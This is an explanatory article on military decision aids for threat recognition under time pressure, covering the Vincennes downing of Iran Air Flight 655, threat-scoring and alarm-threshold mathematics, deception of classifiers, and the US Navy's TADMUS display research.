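# Military decision aids for recognising and responding to threats under time pressure

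## What a threat decision under time pressure involves

A military decision aid is a computer system that gives a human analyses, warnings or recommendations about a possible threat and leaves the formal decision to that human. Navies use such aids to watch the air and sea around a ship, armies use them to help gunners and air-defence crews, and headquarters use them to propose targets. The operator, who uses the aid and decides or advises on the response, often has only minutes or seconds to act, usually on incomplete information. One such decision, made aboard a ship, left an unusually full record because the ship's computers stored their data second by second.

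### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, during the war between Iran and Iraq, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iran Air Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty reconstructed the event for the official US inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), using the ship's data tapes, radio recordings and crew testimony. Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles.

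The radar picked up the airliner over the runway at 06:47 Greenwich time, 47 nautical miles away. Captain Will Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05, and the first of two missiles hit 38 seconds later. He had known of a possible threat for about three minutes and forty seconds. General George Crist, who endorsed the report as head of US Central Command, judged that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

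Rogers spent most of that time on a gunfight between Iranian speedboats and two ships, Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery. One of the cruiser's two guns had jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other on target. The turn threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information centre, where the crew work the radar and weapons consoles.

Set side by side, the data on the tapes and the reports in that room could belong to two different aircraft.

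| | Aegis data tapes | What the crew reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Steady climb, 13,500 feet at impact | Descending; 7,800 feet in the ship's later message |
| Speed | About 380 knots at firing | 445 knots |
| Identification signal | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100 |
| Type | None | F-14 fighter |
| Path | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, about 3.4 miles off its centre | Unlike earlier airliners, and veering towards Montgomery |

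The identification signals are coded replies that an aircraft's transponder sends when a ship interrogates it by radio. All aircraft can answer in Mode III. The Airbus had no equipment for Mode II, and US intelligence had linked Mode II, code 1100, with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty suggests that the false reading may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The identification supervisor selected the new track as it left the airfield and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved across his screen, but the zone from which his equipment accepted replies stayed over the airfield. The atmosphere was carrying radio signals much farther than usual that day, so a reply from an aircraft there could have reached the ship and would have appeared beside the airliner's track. Nobody established which aircraft sent the signal.

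The error about height is harder to explain. A petty officer, the tactical information coordinator, called out falling altitudes as the range closed, while his own console must have shown them rising. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was sure he was watching an attack and unconsciously distorted the data to fit. They arrived after the hearings had closed, so this is only their interpretation of the evidence. The report leaves open the possibility that he may have read out ranges which others took for altitudes, or swapped the two figures. The 7,800 feet in the ship's message matches the height of the falling wreck about half a minute after the missiles hit.

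Aegis did not determine what the aircraft was, although some later papers state that it identified the aircraft as civilian. Its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The system had recorded a steady climb and a Mode III code, both of which fitted an airliner, though Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes flew along civil airways. It had no Mode II signal for this track. The ship's automatic alerts, which the crew had set for inbound contacts at certain ranges, did not go off. The large display showed "F-14" because a crew member had typed it there.

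Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. That is probably fair, but the large screens in front of Rogers could not show height, so he would have had to read it off a small panel of figures. The investigators also could not recover the data from his console, so any account of what he looked at in those minutes relies on testimony.

### Four steps, and what haste does to them

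The decision to fire has four steps: detecting a contact (an object that sensors are tracking and whose identity and intent may be unknown), identifying it, judging its intent, and choosing a response. Crews do not follow these steps in a neat order, but it is useful to separate them because stress and lack of time impair them in different ways.

Detection suffered least. Vincennes had the airliner on radar almost as soon as it took off, although Montgomery, a few miles away, never did. A crew must also keep track of which contact is which. Vincennes first gave the airliner track number 4474, then adopted 4131 from USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away. Three minutes later a British warship used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, and an operator on Vincennes briefly called up that track, the sort of mix-up a crew with more time would sort out. Fogarty found that no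 two objects had shared the airliner's number, and did not count the mix-up among the causes.

Haste affects identification mainly by keeping people from repeating their checks. The identification supervisor looked at the airline timetable when the track first appeared, but the flight had left 27 minutes late. After he announced the Mode II reply, the tactical information coordinator interrogated the aircraft again and got only Mode III, yet the F-14 label stayed. One man jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. The crew therefore had contrary evidence, but they were also dealing with gunfire and an overloaded voice circuit, and they had no quick way to ask anyone outside. US ships in the Gulf had a single radio for civil frequencies, tuned to the distress channel, and retuning it could take an hour.

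The crew also had to judge the aircraft's intent, which its identity alone could not establish, since a fighter may be on patrol and an airliner might in principle be on a suicide mission. They had to infer intent from the aircraft's course straight towards the ship, its falling range and its silence after repeated warnings. Each of these could have an innocent explanation. The pilot was busy with his climb and with two control centres, and was probably not listening to the distress frequency. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. But the crew had heard that F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas and that an attack was possible over the Fourth of July weekend. Once the aircraft had been labelled an F-14, the ambiguous signs all seemed to indicate hostile intent.

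Hutchins and Duffy (1992), in *Decision Making Evaluation Facility for Tactical Teams*, describe a laboratory for the Navy research programme that followed the episode. They say that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, "may have been operating" at the time, and they planned experiments to find out whether trained air-defence crews show the bias at all. Their caution seems right, because a single disaster explained by people who know how it ended is weak evidence for a general tendency in how people think.

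The record shows that the false report of a descent reached Rogers only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided. It came through his air-warfare adviser, who had a console showing the correct height in front of him but did not look at it. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Apart from the stray Mode II reply, the system's data were correct, but the men relied on what they told one another. This is close to the reverse of automation bias, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice.

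A commander has to choose a response before a deadline, which in this case depended on the range of the weapons. The ship's defences worked less well against an aircraft inside ten miles, and Iranian aircraft could carry missiles with a range of up to 13 miles. Rogers told his superiors that he meant to fire at 20 miles, and they agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. At 20 miles he held off, partly because the aircraft was emitting no radar signals, and gained one to two minutes. Waiting was sensible, but it did not help, because the altitudes reported to him were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away and the false reports came during the extra time.

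Stress also affected how operators handled their equipment. The anti-air warfare coordinator, who was new to his post, pressed the wrong button five times while his console prompted him to select a weapon. Another operator requested a guidance radar more than twenty times before the system assigned one.

### Rules of engagement and the burden of proof

After judging intent, a commander must choose a response within the rules of engagement, a force's orders on when and how its members may use force. In the Gulf, these rules required a ship to positively identify an aircraft before declaring it hostile and firing on it, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. After an Iraqi aircraft attacked USS Stark by mistake in 1987, revised rules stressed that commanders need not wait for the other side to shoot first. A supplementary order warned that a suicide attacker would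 most likely behave normally until the last moment, so normal behaviour was no longer strong evidence of peaceful intent. Another standing order told crews to label every track that came from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

That last order mattered a good deal because the airliner carried the label before anyone had mentioned an F-14, and from then on somebody had to show that it was harmless. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Crowe told reporters that Rogers never received clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the fight with the boats.

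The two officers who endorsed the inquiry disagreed about how much the crew's mistakes mattered. Crowe thought they were secondary because, even without the F-14 report, the contact would have remained an assumed enemy and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crist thought the last report, of a rapid descent towards the ship, may have been pivotal. Nobody can settle this now, but if Crowe is right, better reading of the displays would not have saved the airliner, and the default label and the rules had largely shaped the decision before the aircraft took off. Crist himself wanted the labelling order corrected.

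The captain of USS Sides also heard the aircraft called an F-14, but he judged it no threat. He reasoned that its path would not bring it close to his ship, that F-14s had little capability against ships, that it was emitting no radar signals, and that earlier flights had done no harm. His decision shows that the F-14 label alone did not determine the judgement, although the comparison with Vincennes is only partial because the aircraft was flying towards Vincennes, not Sides, and Sides was not in a gunfight.

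### What counts as a decision aid

Aegis served that day as a modest decision aid, by the definition given at the start. It combined measurements into a picture and could raise a few simple alerts, but it did not recommend whether to fire.

A decision aid does more than a sensor and less than an autonomous weapon. A radar may report a contact's range, bearing and height, but not whether the contact is dangerous. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a human approving that attack. A single setting can separate an aid from such a weapon. On 3 July, the crew of Vincennes had one of the ship's close-in guns, which were meant for last-ditch defence, in automatic mode with "hold fire" switched on. A planning tool, such as one that works out routes or ammunition loads before an operation, may use the same data as an aid, but its deadline does not depend on an approaching contact.

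Three main kinds of decision aid are in use. Air-defence aids, on ships and in ground batteries, rank aircraft and missiles by the danger they pose and may suggest which weapon to use against each. Aided target recognition marks possible targets in a soldier's sight or a vehicle's camera image. Target nomination systems search surveillance data and propose people or objects for attack, and a human then approves or rejects each proposal.

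Hutchins and Duffy observe that systems built to help the decision maker often make the job harder, because they are complex and their designers neglect how people take in information. The problem is worst in limited conflicts like the one in the Gulf, where civilians and neutrals move among the combatants and some decisions have no clearly right answer.

Any aid of this kind raises three questions: which judgements are automated, which are left to people, and who sets the terms for the automated ones. On Vincennes very little was automated, and a crew under fire had to make nearly all the judgements. The third question is the easiest to overlook, because the terms are set in advance. Before the airliner took off, a standing order had supplied the label "assumed enemy", and engineers had left altitude off the large screens. Rogers had also rearranged his watch so that his air-warfare adviser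 handled the radio link to headquarters as well, and Fogarty found that this left the officer less able to check the picture for himself. An aid that scores contacts or proposes targets takes over part of the crew's work that morning, so whoever writes its rules shares in every decision based on them.

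## How a machine scores a threat and decides when to raise an alarm

### What a threat score measures

Threat evaluation means estimating how dangerous a contact is to something the force wants to protect, which may be the operator's own ship or a bridge several kilometres away. A typical aid scores each contact, ranks them by score, and alerts the operator when a score passes a set level. The score has to cover capability, opportunity and intent. Capability is the contact's power to do damage, which depends mostly on its type and weapons. Opportunity is its chance to use that power now, given its position and movement. Intent is whether the people controlling it mean to attack.

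Papers differ in how they divide the elements of a threat. *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare* (Hammond, 2017) uses capability, intent and physical proximity, and mentions opportunity as a factor that some authors add. *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2007), a review of aids for ground-based air defence, describes only two usual criteria, capability and intent, and treats closeness as part of capability. However the elements are grouped, a contact must have capability, intent and opportunity to be a present threat. An allied fighter overhead has capability and opportunity but no intent to attack. A hostile bomber flying home has capability, and its crew may intend to come back tomorrow, but it has little opportunity to do harm now.

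Threat is different from identity. A bomber's identity stays the same throughout its flight, but the threat it poses can change within minutes and differs from one defended object to the next. Roux and van Vuuren (2008), in *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment*, divide an air attack into approach, manoeuvre, attack and getaway, and the aircraft is equally hostile in all four phases. If the aircraft releases a long-range missile, the missile becomes a separate threat, and the aid must keep evaluating the aircraft by its remaining weapons.

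In their earlier review, Roux and van Vuuren advise designers to put classification and scoring in separate parts of the system. The first part passes on only the contacts it has marked hostile or unknown, and the second scores them on the assumption that each may be a threat. This separation is tidy, but the scoring part cannot correct a mistake in classification. It gives no score to a hostile aircraft marked friendly, and it scores an airliner along with the bombers if the airliner is marked unknown, as Flight 655 was.

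Capability is fairly easy to assess once the type of aircraft is known, but intent is harder. The review gives three reasons. The relevant evidence may be far apart in space and time; last week's troop movements, for example, may bear on today's flight. The evidence also comes in many unrelated forms, which makes it hard to define a method for using it. Finally, nobody has a good model of how a particular person's purpose leads to their behaviour.

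### The cues officers use

One way to handle the problem of intent is to copy what experienced people do. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) summarises a series of studies of US Navy personnel who averaged three and a half years at sea in air-defence roles on Aegis ships. The studies identified 18 cues, and participants gave six of them the most weight. A participant typically used between 6 and 13 cues for any one aircraft.

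| Rank | Cue | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Origin | Country from which the aircraft most likely came |
| 2 | Identification signal | Mode of the coded transponder reply |
| 3 | Intelligence report | Warnings or background information from outside the ship |
| 4 | Altitude | Height, or whether the aircraft is climbing or descending |
| 5 | Airway | Nearness to a known commercial route |
| 6 | Radar emissions | Type of radar that the aircraft is using |

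The other twelve include most of the measures of opportunity: course, speed, range, closest point of approach, recent manoeuvres, and the aircraft's position relative to the reach of its own weapons. The rest are weapons visible under the wings, the number of aircraft in the formation, coordination with other tracks, whether the aircraft is over land or sea, visibility, and whether friendly ships or patrol aircraft are nearby.

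Range and speed are missing from the top six cues, apparently because the officers began by deciding what kind of aircraft they were looking at. Most of the leading cues help with that. The officers then compared the aircraft with what they expected of that kind, and the better it fitted, the lower they rated the threat. So they combined the two jobs that Roux and van Vuuren want to separate.

The researchers calculated the weights from how often participants used a cue and how early they turned to it. A high weight therefore shows that officers pay attention to a cue, but it does not show that the cue separates attackers from harmless aircraft. Officers might look at origin first because it is always available, or because they were trained to.

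Liebhaber and Feher describe an algorithm built on these findings. It starts from a profile of an aircraft type, such as a commercial airliner, with a baseline threat rating on a scale from 1 to 7 and a range of expected values for each relevant cue. It checks the six leading cues first and raises or lowers the rating according to each value. For an aircraft near a coast, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 to the rating and 500 knots adds 1.8. The algorithm also tracks how well the aircraft fits the profile, and each unexpected value reduces the fit by the weight of that cue. If all six leading cues have expected values, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it checks the remaining cues until the fit returns to 100% or no cues are left.

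When the researchers ran the algorithm on data from one of their experiments, its ratings correlated at 0.708 with those of 17 experienced officers and stayed within the range over which the officers differed from one another. This result is encouraging but modest, because the two sets of ratings share only about half their variation and the reported significance level (p = 0.022) corresponds to only about ten pairs of ratings. The algorithm was also judged against the officers' opinions. An algorithm that imitates officers well will repeat their mistakes, and these studies found no sign that participants dropped their first idea of what an aircraft was when the data conflicted with it.

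The cues often fit both threatening and harmless aircraft. According to Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, crews generally do not consider an aircraft above 20,000 feet a threat and take more interest in one below 10,000 feet, but many aircraft of both kinds fly between those altitudes. A low-flying aircraft may slow down to aim better or for some other reason. Hutchins and colleagues estimate that a decision maker would use about twelve variables if all the data were available, and warn that two or three are not conclusive.

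### Closest approach

Opportunity suits a computer best, because it follows from positions and velocities that the sensors supply. Put the ship at the origin, and let r be the contact's position and v its velocity, both relative to the ship. If neither of them changes course or speed, the contact will be at r + vt after t seconds. The square of its distance from the ship will then be

|r|² + 2t(r·v) + t²|v|²

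where r·v is the scalar product of the two vectors: multiply their matching components and add the results. The distance is smallest where the slope of this expression, 2(r·v) + 2t|v|², equals zero. That gives the time to closest approach:

t = −(r·v) / |v|²

A negative result means that the contact has already passed its closest point and is moving away.

Take a contact at (40, 5), in kilometres, flying at 250 metres per second along the first axis towards the ship. Its velocity is (−0.25, 0) kilometres per second, so r·v is −10 and |v|² is 0.0625. The time to closest approach is 160 seconds. By then the contact will be at (0, 5), which is 5 km from the ship.

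An airliner cruising at a normal speed of 250 metres per second (900 km/h) on a route that passes 5 km to one side of the ship would produce exactly these figures. So would an attacker planning to fire a missile in passing or to turn towards the ship at the last moment. More accurate radar would not help to distinguish them, because both aircraft would have the same position and velocity. The calculation measures only the opportunity to attack and includes no information about intent.

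Hammond extends the calculation to a "time before hit", which assumes that the contact flies to its closest point and then turns at a right angle towards the ship. In the example, the last 5 km take another 20 seconds, for a total of 180. A pilot who turned towards the ship at once would fly only 40.3 km and arrive in about 161 seconds, so this measure can overstate the time the defender has. Roux and van Vuuren also suggest a more pessimistic version, which assumes that the aircraft turns as tightly as it can and then flies at the asset at top speed. That is safer against a real attacker, but it makes every fast aircraft in the area look more dangerous.

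They also describe a score for course. The threat value is the scalar product of two unit vectors, one in the aircraft's direction of flight and one pointing from the aircraft to the asset, and it is set to zero for any aircraft flying away. For the contact above, the score starts at 0.99, close to the maximum, falls to 0.89 when the contact is 10 km short of its closest point, and reaches zero at that point. A score based on time to the ship would rise over the same period, so two reasonable measures move in opposite directions as the same aircraft approaches. The course score belongs to a group of measures intended to give early warning of intent, but it is a weak guide to intent because an airliner on a normal flight starts at 0.99.

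### Ways of combining the evidence

The simplest way for an aid to turn many cues into one result is a set of if-then rules. Hammond gives the example of a decision tree. If the contact does not give a friendly identification signal, the aid checks its type. If the type is military, the aid checks whether the contact's fire-control radar is on, and so on until the tree gives a threat level. Combat systems commonly use such rules, which come from military doctrine. An officer can read them and see why a contact got its level. But the rules treat uncertain measurements as certain. If a rule depends on whether an aircraft is below 10,000 feet, a small radar error at 10,050 feet can change the answer. A missing measurement can also leave the tree with no branch to follow.

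A variant compares each measurement with a range. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison) describes a prototype US Navy aid that checks a contact's data against typical values for threats and for non-threats, and marks each item as a fit, a misfit or unknown. The "unknown" category is useful because it avoids treating a missing signal as a sign that the contact is harmless.

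Roux and van Vuuren propose running three sorts of model side by side. The lowest level only flags a contact for the operator's attention. Some flags depend on fixed limits and are raised when, for example, an aircraft enters a prohibited zone or uses electronic countermeasures. Others depend on the aircraft's own history. The aid calculates the aircraft's average speed and raises a flag when its current speed differs from that average by more than a chosen number of standard deviations. This approach requires almost no knowledge of the enemy, but it doesn't show which of two suspicious aircraft is the greater threat.

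The middle level produces numbers between 0 and 1, including the time and course scores above, and combines them in a weighted sum. A battery may be protecting several assets at once, so each aircraft gets a separate score for each asset. The aid multiplies each score by the priority of that asset and adds the results:

total threat of aircraft j = Σ (priority of asset k × threat of j to k)

where the priorities add up to 1. Suppose that a battery defends a command post and a bridge. Aircraft A scores 0.9 against the command post and 0.1 against the bridge, and aircraft B scores 0.2 and 0.8. With priorities of 0.6 for the command post and 0.4 for the bridge, A totals 0.58 and B 0.44, so A heads the list. If the commander swaps the priorities, A drops to 0.42 and B rises to 0.56. Nothing about the aircraft has changed. Forces normally set these priorities before deployment, according to how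 much an asset matters to the mission, how easily it could be repaired and how vulnerable it is. The operator sees a ranked list of threats that already contains that decision.

The top-level model estimates the probability that an aircraft will attack or destroy a given asset by matching its movements to known combinations of aircraft, weapon and attack technique. It should give the most realistic results if the information about the enemy is good, but that information is hard to get because air forces keep their attack techniques secret. The proposal is therefore to run this model in the background until it finds one combination much more probable than the rest.

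A Bayesian network is a common way of building such a model. It is a diagram of linked variables, each with a table of probabilities that depend on the variables before it. Hammond works through a small one with only three: capability, hostile intent and threat. The contact has a 0.9 probability of being capable of an attack. If it is capable, the probability of hostile intent is 0.7, and if not, 0.2. The probability that it is a threat is 1.0 if it has both capability and intent, 0.2 with intent alone, 0.1 with capability alone, and 0 with neither. Adding up the four cases gives

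0.9 × 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0 = 0.661

or 66.1%. The figure looks precise, but no observation of this particular contact has gone into it, and it simply restates the tables. If the probability of intent in a capable aircraft were 0.1 instead of 0.7, which would still be high for a busy civil air route, the same sum would come to 17.5%. The benefit of the network appears when evidence arrives. If a sensor confirms that the aircraft is capable of an attack, Hammond's figure rises from 66.1% to 73%, and every other linked probability changes consistently with it.

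He prefers a related method, the evidential network, which uses Dempster-Shafer theory. In ordinary probability, any belief not assigned to "hostile" must go to "not hostile", but an evidential network can leave some of it uncommitted. If an officer is 90% confident that an aircraft with its fire-control radar on will release a weapon, the other 10% represents lack of knowledge rather than evidence that the aircraft will hold its fire. This method describes poor information more accurately, but the mathematics is harder.

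However, an operator with a list to work through needs a single number for each contact, and reducing the assessment to one number partly hides how much information the aid lacks. The usual conversion, which Hammond's procedure also includes, divides uncommitted belief equally among the possibilities. With only two possibilities, a contact about which the aid has no information is rated 50% likely to be hostile, which is far too high in airspace full of civil traffic.

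Learned classifiers replace hand-written tables with a function that a computer fits to labelled examples. They suit inputs for which nobody can write a good rule, such as camera images or the pattern that a jet engine's rotating parts leave in a radar echo. These inputs mostly help identify an object. Learning to recognise intent is much harder, because records of real attacks are few and the right label is often in doubt. An aircraft that turned away may have been harmless, or its pilot may have abandoned an attack. Developers can add simulated attacks, but then the classifier learns the simulation author's idea of how an enemy behaves.

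### Hits, false alarms and base rates

Any method can miss a real threat or raise a false alarm over a harmless contact. Hutchins and colleagues compare the loss of the Iranian airliner, a human false alarm, with the attack on USS Stark, a human miss in which the commander thought the approaching aircraft was harmless and held his fire.

Developers usually describe an alarm by its hit rate, the share of real threats that set it off, and its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless contacts that do. An operator who hears the alarm needs to know the probability that this contact is a threat. That probability also depends on the base rate, the share of all contacts in that setting that are threats.

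The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common hostile contacts are, even when the equipment is the same. For example, an alarm might have a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. If 1 contact in 500 is hostile on a quiet patrol, then 50,000 contacts include 100 hostile ones, and 95 of them set off the alarm. So do 2% of the 49,900 harmless contacts, or 998. The operator hears 1,093 alarms, of which about 9% are correct. If 1 contact in 10 is hostile in an air battle, the same number of contacts produces 4,750 correct alarms and 900 false ones, so about 84% are correct.

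A contact that sets off no alarm is also more likely to be hostile in the battle (about 1 chance in 180) than on the quiet patrol (about 1 in 9,800).

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the same answers using odds. The hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate is the likelihood ratio, here 0.95/0.02, or 47.5. This means the alarm is 47.5 times as likely to sound for a hostile contact as for a harmless one. Multiplying the odds before the alarm by this ratio gives the odds after it. On patrol, the odds that a contact is hostile start at 1 to 499 and rise to roughly 1 to 10.5, which is again about 9%.

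A second alarm of the same quality would raise the probability of a threat from 9% to about 82% if its errors were unrelated to those of the first, but such independence is rare. Two alarms that draw on one radar track will share its errors, and a contact's distance from an airway, unusual heading and lack of a flight plan may all result from one innocent diversion round a storm. An aid that multiplies such cues together as if they were independent counts the same fact several times and produces far too much confidence.

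The base rate is also the hardest number to find out. Attacks are so rare that past counts give a poor estimate, and the rate may change overnight when a crisis begins. An intelligence warning of an attack this weekend is in effect a claim about the base rate, and even a vague warning may change the result more than a good sensor does.

### Where to set the threshold

Most scores are continuous, so somebody has to choose the alarm threshold, the level above which the aid displays or declares a threat. Lowering it catches more attackers but produces more false alarms. Suppose that on the quiet patrol a lower threshold raises the hit rate from 95% to 99% and the false-alarm rate from 2% to 10%. Among 50,000 contacts, 100 of them hostile, the aid now catches 4 more attackers and disturbs the crew with 3,992 more false alarms, or 998 for each additional attacker. Whether the lower threshold is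 worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss an attacker than to raise a false alarm.

The trade can be written as a rule. Let p be the probability that a contact is hostile, given all the evidence. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, and count correct results as costing nothing. If the aid raises the alarm, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it stays silent, the expected cost is pM. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

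pM > (1 − p)F, that is, when p/(1 − p) > F/M

The left side of the second form is the odds that the contact is hostile. By Bayes' theorem these equal the likelihood ratio L of the evidence times the odds before the evidence came in, which are b/(1 − b) for a base rate of b. Putting that in and rearranging gives the threshold:

alarm when L > ((1 − b)/b) × (F/M)

The machine raises an alarm when the evidence for a threat outweighs the odds against one, multiplied by the ratio of the harm from a false alarm to the harm from a miss. This threshold can vary widely.

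| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | L needed when 1 contact in 500 is hostile | L needed when 1 contact in 10 is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 499 | 9 |
| 10 times as high | 49.9 | 0.9 |
| 100 times as high | 4.99 | 0.09 |

If a miss is treated as ten times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm described earlier narrowly fails the test on the quiet patrol, because its likelihood ratio is 47.5 and the rule requires 49.9. In the battle, with the same weighting, the rule requires only 0.9. A ratio between 0.9 and 1 favours a harmless explanation, but the rule still calls for an alarm.

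No sensor can supply F and M. Their values depend partly on what follows the alarm. If the alarm only asks the operator to take another look, a false one wastes a few seconds of attention, and a low threshold is sensible as long as there are not too many alarms. But a false alarm may kill everyone aboard an airliner if the crew treats it as grounds to fire. An aid that uses a single threshold for both purposes will be badly set for at least one of them.

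The remaining part of the choice is moral. Suppose that a missed attack would kill 30 sailors and a mistaken shot would kill 300 passengers. If every life counts equally, F is ten times M, and by the rule above the probability of a threat has to exceed 10/11, or about 91%, to justify firing. If the life of a crew member counts ten times as much as a stranger's, F and M are equal, and the probability only has to exceed 50%. Two people who agree completely about the radar data can therefore disagree about whether to fire because they value the lives differently. Whoever sets the threshold decides how to weigh those lives before the contact appears.

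The prototype aid that Hutchins and colleagues describe, like many systems, raised alerts by preset criteria for key events and required responses. Any such criterion has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, so it implies a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm, even if nobody worked one out. If a navy fixes the required likelihood ratio at 50 for routine patrols, where 1 contact in 500 is hostile, the setting implies that a miss is about ten times as bad as a false alarm. If the ship then sails into a battle where 1 contact in 10 is hostile and nobody changes the setting, it implies that a false alarm is more than five times as bad as a miss.

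The rule assumes that p is a probability, which a threat rating from 1 to 7 is not. To use the rule with such a rating, developers would have to measure how often hostile and harmless contacts receive each rating, and very few hostile contacts occur in peacetime. The rule also leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence, which is often the best one, at least until the contact comes within range to attack.

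### Unfamiliar and deceptive contacts

Hit rates and false-alarm rates measured in tests apply to operations only if the contacts there resemble those in the tests. That resemblance is doubtful for any scoring method, and its absence is a particular problem for learned classifiers. A typical classifier divides 100% among the categories in its training data. If the input is a new type of drone, the classifier still divides the full 100% among the old types, and it may assign nearly all of it to one of them. A high percentage therefore means that the input looks much more like one known category than the others, though it may not look much like any of them.

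When an alarm becomes less accurate, the share of its alarms that are right falls proportionally more if threats are rare. Suppose that the alarm with a 95% hit rate and a 2% false-alarm rate is moved to a coast with different air traffic, haze and types of aircraft, where its hit rate falls to 80% and its false-alarm rate rises to 6%. If 1 contact in 500 is hostile, the share of alarms that are right drops from about 9% to under 3%. In a battle where 1 contact in 10 is hostile, it drops from 84% to 60%. The crew may not notice for some time, since the display looks the same and they never learn what most contacts were.

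Developers can add a separate check that measures how far an input lies from the training examples and marks it "unfamiliar" when the distance is too great. This gives the operator a reason to look at the raw data. But the check also needs a threshold, with the same trade-off between misses and false alarms, and it tends to work worst on unfamiliar contacts that superficially resemble familiar ones.

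Liebhaber and Feher's algorithm stops after the six leading cues if all of them have expected values. This copies how busy officers work, and for ordinary traffic it saves time at little risk. But an enemy will try to produce those expected values, and the pilot controls at least four of the six cues. He can transmit a civil identification code, fly at an airliner's height, keep to an airway and leave his radar off. With some planning he may also be able to approach from a neutral country. The algorithm might therefore never examine a well-disguised attacker's speed or closest point of approach.

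Attackers can mislead a decision aid by behaving like airliners. Suppose 90% of harmless aircraft use a civil code and keep to an airway, but only 10% of attackers do. Seeing this behaviour then divides the odds of an attack by nine. If 1 contact in 10 is hostile, the probability falls from 10% to about 1.2%. Once attackers also behave this way 90% of the time, the behaviour no longer helps to identify them and the true probability stays at 10%, but an aid that uses the old tables will still report 1.2%. Hand-built and learned networks are equally prone to this error, but an officer can inspect and correct the tables in a hand-built one if someone notices that the enemy has changed tactics.

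An attacker may also be able to fool a learned image recogniser by experimenting on a similar model to find small changes to an image, or a pattern to paint on an object, that produce the category the attacker wants. These changes may mean nothing to a human, so an operator who has time to compare the label with the picture may catch the error.

Secrecy offers a partial defence, since an enemy cannot easily imitate the harmless profile without knowing which cues count. Roux and van Vuuren found that the inner workings of these systems are usually secret, and that each new design team has to reinvent much of what earlier teams had done. Secrecy also keeps independent researchers from measuring the hit and false-alarm rates needed to set a sensible threshold.

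## How displays are designed to help experts recognise a threat

A score or an alarm affects a decision only if the operator sees it and takes it in before time runs out. According to Hutchins and colleagues, the designers of earlier tactical aids mainly wanted to take over heavy calculations and pass information along faster. In the 1990s, US Navy researchers instead studied how experienced officers reach a decision, then built a display around what they found.

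### Matching a pattern and building a story

Classical decision theory recommends comparing options thoroughly. The decision-maker lists the relevant features of the problem and all the possible responses, chooses and weights the criteria, rates every response on every criterion, and picks the response with the best total. Comparing four responses on five criteria requires twenty ratings and five weights. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers 15 kilometres for every minute the comparison takes.

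The psychologist Gary Klein's model of recognition-primed decision describes how experts decide in a hurry. The expert compares the features of the situation with patterns from earlier cases until one fits, then recalls the response that usually worked. The expert uses any time left to check whether that response is feasible. For example, an officer who has often seen patrol aircraft leave a certain coast, turn at 30 miles and go home will recognise the next one by its height, speed and heading, and will just keep watching it, without comparing several responses.

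Sometimes no pattern fits, because the facts contradict one another or an important one is missing. People then build a causal explanation that accounts for all the evidence, and fill the gaps with assumptions. This is called story generation, or explanation-based reasoning. Suppose an aircraft keeps to an airway and transmits a civil code, but it is flying low and fast towards the ship and does not answer the radio. An officer could explain this by assuming either an airliner with an emergency and a broken radio, or an attacker with a false code and a weapon that nobody has seen. Building an explanation takes longer than recognising a pattern, but the officer can see from the assumptions what to check next.

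The Navy's designers relied on an earlier task analysis of a ship's captain and his tactical action officer. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, report that 87% of the information exchanges involved in assessing the situation were feature matching, or comparison with known patterns, and 12% were story generation. The officers chose a response by recognising a tactic that suited the rules of engagement in 94% of cases and by working one out from general experience in the other 6%.

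These figures are a good reason to build a display for fast recognition, but they count exchanges without measuring how much depended on each. The contacts with conflicting features probably include most of the ones a crew is likely to shoot at by mistake, so the 12% may matter disproportionately. Recognition also depends on the patterns an officer already knows. Few officers have seen a real attack, and most of what they know about how one looks comes from exercises and briefings.

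### What the designers left to people

The US Navy started the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress programme after the losses involving USS Stark and USS Vincennes. Before designing anything, the researchers watched experienced crews use their existing equipment to handle crowded, ambiguous scenarios in a simulator. The crews periodically lost track of the situation. They confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, remembered a climbing aircraft as a descending one, and attached past events to the wrong contact. Some kept their first assessment of a contact throughout a scenario, whatever they learned later. Most of the recorded errors, however, were failures to take a defensive measure or a step that the rules of engagement required.

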